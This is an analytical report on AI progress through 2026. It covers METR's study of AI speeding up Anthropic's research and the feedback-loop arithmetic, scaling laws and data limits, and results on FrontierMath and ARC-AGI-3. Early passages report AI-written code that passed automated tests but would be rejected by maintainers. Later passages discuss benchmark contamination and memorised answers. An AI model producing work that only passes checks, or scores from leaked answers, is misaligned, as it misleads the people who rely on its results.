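The restriction to well-specified tasks matters more for the research loop. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Programming already has a gap of this kind. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of a set of AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant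 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The redactions make it hard to judge how serious these weaknesses are. METR based its conclusions partly on evidence it could not publish, so the published figures may understate its case. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the central conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on the study, which implies that some did not share it.

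### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that applies to the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR called the 80% very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

The remaining argument is mostly by elimination. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up in late 2025 but can't explain why it lasted. This is plausible, but only if no other explanation has been missed.

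Tadepalli thinks METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration leaves out growth in R&D compute, which is used for experiments to decide how to build models rather than for training them. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more R&D compute. In Greenblatt's formula, when labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the combined effect. Tadepalli therefore calculates AI's share as 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

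His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, because the amount of compute it used for R&D is not public. The extra compute might also count as an indirect effect of AI, since better AI made it worth having. But the distinction between compute and labour matters for forecasting, because a laboratory can move chips from other uses into research only until it runs out of them. After that, the loop has to depend on labour.

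Cotra makes the opposite kind of estimate. She assumes that AI caused the doubling and works out how much faster the researchers must have become:

1. Overall progress is the growth in training compute plus the growth in software. If each used to contribute half and compute growth has not changed, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software contributed two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3.
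2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour every month. After several months, Cotra puts the necessary factor at about 10.

By labour, Cotra means speed of work, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Anthropic staff told METR that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

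The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The 12 came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The calculation also assumes no unusual growth in R&D compute. If Anthropic had doubled that compute relative to its earlier trend, a threefold software speed-up would need a 4.5-fold increase in labour instead of a 9-fold one.

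People's estimates of their own speed-up are generally unreliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates were that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefit.

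Anthropic's researchers still direct the work. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, which is still some way from the situation METR studied, and human judgement remains one of the steps that can slow the loop.

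### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's published measurements mostly support an acceleration but vary in their estimates of its size. The Decoder reported the results of a staff survey, and Brinsa compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic reported | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| March | Among 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold | Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower |
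| April to June | Each engineer merged eight times as much code per day as before coding agents | Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic called the figure almost certainly an overstatement of productivity |
| August | AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace | Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version |
| August | Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February | Claude models made the ratings |
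| September | The Claude Opus 5.5 system card found no sustained doubling, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 times | Newer internal models later raised the estimate |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's June document on AI that builds itself, which also reports that Claude's share of merged code was above 80% in May. The 26% figure comes from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model.

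A large gain in code output can produce a much smaller gain in research progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if researchers produce eight times as much code and the quality of each line has not fallen, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Other METR staff disagreed with his assumptions.

Cotra's formula gives a rough estimate of how such gains affect overall progress. If software and training compute each contribute half of progress, and labour and experiments matter equally for software, doubling the researchers' labour raises overall progress by only about 20%. The fourfold gain in the staff survey would raise it by 50%, and a twelvefold gain would slightly more than double it. This may explain why Anthropic reported eight times as much code but did not find that the pace of research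 had doubled.

The 26% is harder to interpret. It is the share of work that Claude leads under human supervision, which doesn't directly measure speed. If that share is the easy quarter of the work, the rest may take much longer to automate. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first ones.

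Brinsa writes that the private version of the August report put the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

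METR (2026) had already found similar problems in May, in a survey from Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion that risk from the models of the time was very low, but largely because of other evidence.

The September finding of no sustained doubling doesn't clearly contradict METR's estimate of about two. An estimate of at least 1.5 allows for a higher number, METR's overall range goes down to 1.3, and METR measured newer models. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks". Disclosing how much R&D compute the company used would help most to settle Tadepalli's objection.

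### One-time speed-up or self-sustaining acceleration

AI can double a laboratory's pace of progress without creating a self-sustaining loop. Suppose capability would grow at a steady pace without help from AI, and AI adds a research loop whose elasticities multiply to r. If r is below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − r) times what it would have been. With r = 0.5, the pace eventually doubles and then stays constant.

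By this formula, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values of r between about 0.23 and 0.67, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. None of these values would sustain an explosion. But the formula describes a process that has settled, and Anthropic's may still be changing. A loop with r above 1 would also pass through a doubling on its way to higher speeds, so one year of data at about twice the old pace can't show whether r is above or below 1.

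Some causes of acceleration are temporary. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, suggesting it was about five times larger. Anthropic might have brought forward later gains by making a jump in size that it could not keep repeating at the same rate. At the time, Todd found this more plausible than a feedback loop. METR's later data make it less likely to be the whole explanation, because the new pace continued for months and training compute had not grown unusually fast.

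New training methods can also steepen the trend, even if AI isn't doing the research. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of four measures, including its index. Two separate lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Their arrival can't easily explain a second acceleration in October 2025, because they had already appeared during METR's baseline period.

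Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps two conclusions apart. He finds METR's results strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. For the second conclusion he divides the loop into three stages:

- More capability provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability came with a large rise in labour.
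- More labour increases total research effort. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest views on bottlenecks, but shortages of compute could still slow progress later.
- More effort produces more capability. This stage looks slightly stronger, since part of the recent progress came from improvements that were simply easier to make than before, such as those in reinforcement learning.

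His second point depends on Tadepalli being wrong. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more R&D compute as AI made them faster, the doubling does not show that labour alone can speed up research. Davidson raises another possible limit. Some new algorithms may work only in very large models, so a laboratory might need ever larger training runs to discover and use them.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding also covers only a year. In the growth model with β = 0.8, a laboratory could see very little slowing in the first year even though the loop eventually runs down.

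In September, a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues had suggested more sceptically that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seemed to be getting stronger. METR's study gives some reason to raise that estimate, but both papers are consistent with a product of elasticities that is higher than before but still below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' model also distinguishes "narrow" capability, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from "broad" capability at economically valuable work. METR measured progress mainly on tasks that are easy to grade, so its study can't show how much of the gain is broad.

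In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam says he thinks AI is advancing much more slowly on real work than forecasts based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. He compares these forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. He thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of what researchers do.

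Naam has also estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that means multiplying r by five to ten to reach 1, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would eventually raise the pace by only 11 to 25%. This is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate unless something other than AI caused most of the acceleration or the benchmarks greatly exaggerate it, both of which are possible. Anthropic has not released comparable figures on real tasks, so Naam used data from other companies, which can't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

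METR's result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that AI has hardly affected the pace of research than against the claim that the loop cannot sustain itself. Better evidence that it can would be a growth rate that keeps rising over several years, on messy tasks as well as tidy ones, without unusual growth in either kind of compute. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that this compounding has already begun. Davidson thinks progress might or might not keep accelerating, but he expects full automation of AI research to make it two to three times faster even if the acceleration then stops.

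## The case that scaled learning becomes general intelligence

METR's figures describe how fast models are improving at tasks that are easy to grade. People who expect this improvement to end in general intelligence need a further argument, and the usual one starts from the loss that models minimise in pretraining:

1. As developers add weights, data and computation, a model's prediction error falls by a predictable amount.
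2. Text records so much of human thought that a model needs general abilities, such as reasoning, to predict it well.
3. Those abilities carry over to tasks that the model never met in training.
4. Developers can keep scaling until the abilities match a person's across widely different tasks.

If all four premises hold, the continuation scenario follows. The claim about prediction error has much better evidence than the rest.

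### The scaling law

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. A short formula described their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. Nobody can be sure what comes after "She opened the".
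- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. The 2022 paper gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a laboratory with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text.

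| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for size, A/N^α | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for data, B/D^β | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The difference means the typical probability for the correct next token rises only from just under 14% to just over 14%, when a perfect predictor would manage about 18%. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

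According to the formula, halving Chinchilla's remaining gap above E would take ten times the weights and ten times the text, and therefore a hundred times the computation.

The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded its results too much. The faulty constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per weight. The corrected ones give about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. They also raise E to 1.82, which leaves about a third less room for Chinchilla to improve. The form of the law survived the refit, but an error of this size in E is a reason not to use the formula to estimate how good the best possible model would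 be.

The form has also worked well for forecasting. Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), an imagined debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic, quotes OpenAI's statement that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation.

### What developers scale now

The 2022 formula covers only pretraining, and developers no longer follow it closely even there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this calculation leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Companies with many users often train a smaller model on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

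They also scale two things the formula leaves out. One is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In 2023 Patel's sceptic could still object that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning adds to models' underlying abilities. The believer replied that it would start to work once models solved hard problems one time in a hundred, because training could then raise that to ten and later to ninety. Events since then have mostly favoured the believer, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the company's September 2026 flagship.

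The other is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model of Chinchilla's size could write 100,000 tokens of reasoning with about one forty-millionth of the computation used to train it. A developer can therefore use thousands of times more computation on one hard problem than on an ordinary question.

However, extra attempts have diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Together the runs solved 46% of the problems, but other runs in Epoch's records had solved all but one of these. Later models solved a much larger share, so better training improved results beyond what repeated attempts alone could achieve.

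### From better prediction to general abilities

Patel's believer makes the standard argument that prediction requires general abilities. To predict the next paragraph of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, a model has to follow the gene-centred view of evolution. To predict a new short story, it needs some grasp of how people behave. Memorising phrases helps with common sentences but stops helping when the text is new, so training then favours internal procedures that work more widely.

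The history of AI offers some support. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly made the same mistake. They built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, later overtook those programs. AlphaZero, for example, beat Stockfish, a program full of human chess knowledge.

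If Sutton is right, laboratories may not have to design separate parts for planning or common sense, because a large enough learner will develop those abilities itself. The essayist Gwern drew a similar conclusion from GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 used an old design with known flaws, learned from raw text and cost little by the standards of government or industry, so he expected much larger and better models to follow.

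But all of Sutton's examples were tasks with a clear measure of success, which many human tasks lack. His lesson also favours general learning methods as a class rather than language models in particular, and he has since criticised language models.

A more direct objection is that lower prediction error does not guarantee any particular ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, and a valuable skill may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a piece of arithmetic, and a model's probability for the right answer on those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by only 0.0002, less than a two-hundredth of the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. Even an almost perfect forecast of the loss could therefore fail to show when the model learned to do arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists two related complications: abilities that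 seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and tasks on which larger models do worse.

Defenders of scaling can answer that the gap above E is finite, and that as it closes, a model has to learn even the rare skills that help it predict. Patel thinks a model with no gap left would be clever enough to automate most cognitive work. That seems plausible for skills that leave clear traces in text, but less so for skills that people rarely write down. Developers are also unlikely to bring the gap close to zero if each halving takes a hundred times the computation.

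The better reply is to test the abilities directly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) says loss can be an imperfect guide to performance, which is why the Chinchilla team also tested their conclusions on a range of tasks.

### Breadth across benchmarks

If training gave models a separate skill for every subject, a model's score in one subject would say little about its score in another. In practice the scores tend to rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this when it describes each model's results on many benchmarks with a single number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the index by subject:

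| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

Both models are near the top in everything shown, but Astra's 6-point difference between subjects is three times its overall lead over Fable. A common factor seems to separate strong models from weak ones, but the order among the strongest depends on the subject.

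The correlation is weaker evidence for a shared ability than it seems, because a company with more money can train its models more on both mathematics and code, and both scores will rise even if neither skill helps the other. Evidence that training on one subject improves another is more useful. Patel says that training on code makes models reason better in ordinary language, which is hard to explain if the skills are separate.

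### FrontierMath

The most dramatic recent rise in scores came on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the benchmark as 50 research-level problems, written by professional mathematicians, that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch publishes two of the problems as samples and tests models on the other 48.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on this set and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. In September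 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models.

The correction probably accounts for part of the jump from 38% on the original set to 75% on the corrected one. The 38%, by GPT-5.4 Pro, was the last record on the original set that Epoch reported in detail. If 42% of the old problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored only 58%, and 38% would have been about two-thirds of what was achievable. That assumption is extreme, because many errors leave a problem solvable. Even under it, the correction can't explain the rise from 5% to 38% on the original set or from 75% to 97.6% on the corrected one.

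High scores can also come from leaked test material. If a problem or a close copy is in the training data, a model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented such contamination in widely used benchmarks. FrontierMath is vulnerable to this because OpenAI paid for it and has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions.

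Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a check on whether OpenAI's access to some of the problems and solutions inflated the model's score. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those that Epoch had kept back, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems but only some of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the check doesn't cover Astra.

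The answer to an unsolved problem can't have leaked into a model's training data. OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten open questions in mathematics and computer science, with formal proofs that a computer can check. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. He cautions that a valid formal proof might still prove something slightly different from the claim. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success, so the ten results do not show how often Astra succeeds.

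A fixed list of problems gives a better idea of what Astra can do. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős for their interest and difficulty, and gave each AI a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove them. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. These two discoveries are good evidence that its ability extends beyond its training data. The score also shows how much harder these problems are than those in a benchmark Astra had nearly solved.

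Results in other fields are less reassuring. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flaws in software. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Harder problems may explain part of the drop, but familiarity with published flaws is an obvious explanation for the rest. Mathematics is also unusually easy to verify, so even a perfect FrontierMath score would be weak evidence that the ability transfers to messy work.

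### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, argued in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that the abilities of current models are already broad enough. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have general intelligence, although no person is free of error or good at everything.
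2. We judge that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The evidence we look for is breadth across subjects and real skill within them.
3. It would be unfair to hold machines to a stricter standard.
4. Current language models meet the standard we use for people, so they have general intelligence too.

For the last step, they describe three levels of evidence, which Johnson summarises in an article for the university. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery. They think models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would disqualify almost everyone. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limits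 did not reduce his intelligence.

Philosophers raised several objections in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, but dismisses tasks that involve movement as a human-centred requirement, although its own definition is human-centred. Will Conner thought the commentary was too quick to set aside the idea that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. Others doubted that behaviour alone can show understanding.

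The commentary is weakest on learning, which matters for whether current methods are enough. To the complaint that models need far more data than children, it replies that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both take up an unfamiliar game, the slower learner may need another ten years. That difference matters if general intelligence is defined by becoming competent at new tasks, and most of the commentary's evidence concerns tasks that models can already do.

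The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question itself. In *Turing cycles* (2026) he notes that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use to mean something close to superintelligence. He also thinks intelligence testing has encouraged people to treat intelligence as one thing. In his view, human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the claim that machines have it may be true in one sense and false in another.

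In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a similar idea in more detail. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Human abilities come in familiar combinations, so we expect someone who can prove theorems to be able to count objects in a picture. AI has a different structure and history, so it can be superhuman at one task and fail at another that seems easier. They call this "strange intelligence" and argue that ranking it on a single scale requires arbitrary choices.

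Which of two systems ranks higher overall can depend on how the subjects are weighted, and nothing about the systems determines which weights are correct. For example, system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in interpreting pictures, while system B scores 60 in both. If the subjects count equally, A leads by 65 to 60. If pictures count three times as much as mathematics, B leads by 60 to 52.5.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an absurd mistake doesn't prove that a model lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. They also argue that an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere. An IQ test may predict a person's other abilities because those abilities tend to go together in people, but machines may not show the same pattern.

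This weakens the scaling argument if "human level" is supposed to be a single point on a line. Its defenders can drop that assumption and claim only that models will become competent at an ever wider range of tasks. The weighting problem also wouldn't arise if a future system were better than people at everything, just as a system C with scores of 95 and 70 ranks above both A and B whatever the weights. Current models are not better than people at everything. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for long-term memory storage.

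OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has made a claim similar to the one in *Nature*, suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores partly to heavy prompt optimisation.

### Data and money

Even if scaling works, developers could run out of text. Patel's sceptic estimated that training an AI able to write a good scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. At 20 tokens per weight, training a model with N weights takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. With 10³⁵ operations, developers could train a model with about 29 quadrillion weights, but they would need about 580 quadrillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the text that the sceptic thought was available. A few twofold improvements in efficiency would make little difference to a shortage of that size.

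Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla formula has no term for repetition, since it describes models trained on most of their text only once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds the number of passes through the data and a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of patterns that apply more widely. Under the extended formula, as data becomes more expensive, the best plan is to train smaller networks with more passes through a smaller collection of text, though the overfitting penalty limits how far a developer can take this.

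The more important reply is that the sceptic's estimate was far too high, at least for mathematics. No training run has come near 10³⁵ operations, yet Astra found publishable results, and people used the same model to turn them into papers. Developers achieved this partly by generating their own training problems and letting models reason for longer, so they needed much less new human writing than the sceptic had assumed. The shortage of good data remains a serious objection where no verifier exists.

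Money is another limit. In 2023 Patel's believer calculated that developers could scale GPT-4 up by a factor of 10,000 before spending even 1% of world output. By the original Chinchilla constants, 10,000 times the computation would shrink a Chinchilla-like model's gap above E to a quarter of its size. Whether that is enough depends on which abilities require closing the rest of the gap, and the formula doesn't predict this. Better algorithms would achieve more with the same computation, which is one reason AI's effect on research speed matters to the argument.

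Patel estimated a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040. He gave a 30% chance that the sceptic was right, mainly because synthetic data might not work. That doubt now applies mostly to subjects where answers are hard to check.

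## What some AI researchers say current methods lack

Before the results of 2026, 76% of the 475 researchers who responded to one survey thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025 as part of its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research.

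The respondents were not a random sample of the field, and the phrase they judged is vague. Someone who took it to mean pretraining larger models on more text could have answered "unlikely" and still been optimistic about reasoning models, which were only a few months old. The answer also leaves unclear what is missing. Researchers who have tried to identify what current methods lack have mostly proposed efficient learning, learning that continues after release, models of the physical world, or explicit symbols.

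### Efficient learning of new skills

François Chollet set out his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He starts from the fact that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough knowledge or practice. Skill alone therefore reveals little about intelligence, and a fair measure has to take account of what the system started with. Leaving out some weighting terms, Chollet's measure for a single task is roughly

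intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts the task, and experience is its practice at the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. The full measure is an average over a range of tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent.

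Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, agrees that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. That doubt seems right, but it matters less to whether a machine can become competent at unfamiliar tasks, which mostly requires efficient learning.

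Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, language models without step-by-step reasoning still do badly on these puzzles. Scores rose only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs would not be enough, but the gains came from applying more reinforcement learning and more computation per question to the same kind of network.

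According to the paper, later models had probably practised, by accident or design, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A data loop can supply such practice, because a model can invent the puzzles and a program can check its answers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not explained the colour code or mentioned ARC-AGI.

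The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player has to bring a symbol across a map to another object, changing the symbol several times on the way. A newcomer has to find out which keys move what, notice what changes the symbol, and guess that the symbol has to match something at the goal. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

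The score depends on how many moves a player needs:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If a good human player finishes a level in 10 moves and an AI takes 20, the AI gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for unusually quick solutions, and later levels count for more. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

The foundation claims that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the claim does not mean that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

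| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score on semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The first row comes from the April revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under slightly different scoring rules. The best score at launch was below 1% under both sets of rules.

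The two September results come from the same model, Astra. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other setup also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the conversation when it grew too long, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

OpenAI had already found in July that such details matter. The test software then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is only enough for about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

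The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore shows that Astra could work out the rules but lost much of its score in the standard setup because of limits on what it could remember. It doesn't show that OpenAI secretly gave it hints. Chollet objects to software designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores achieved with software designed for particular games can be very misleading. For example, a system from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

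Neither 99.9% nor 62.7% is Astra's "real" ability. People play with their memories intact, which is a reason to use the higher score when comparing Astra with humans. Comparisons between models need the same setup, so the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

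The gap also can't show whether Astra had practised on similar games, since practice would help in both setups. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

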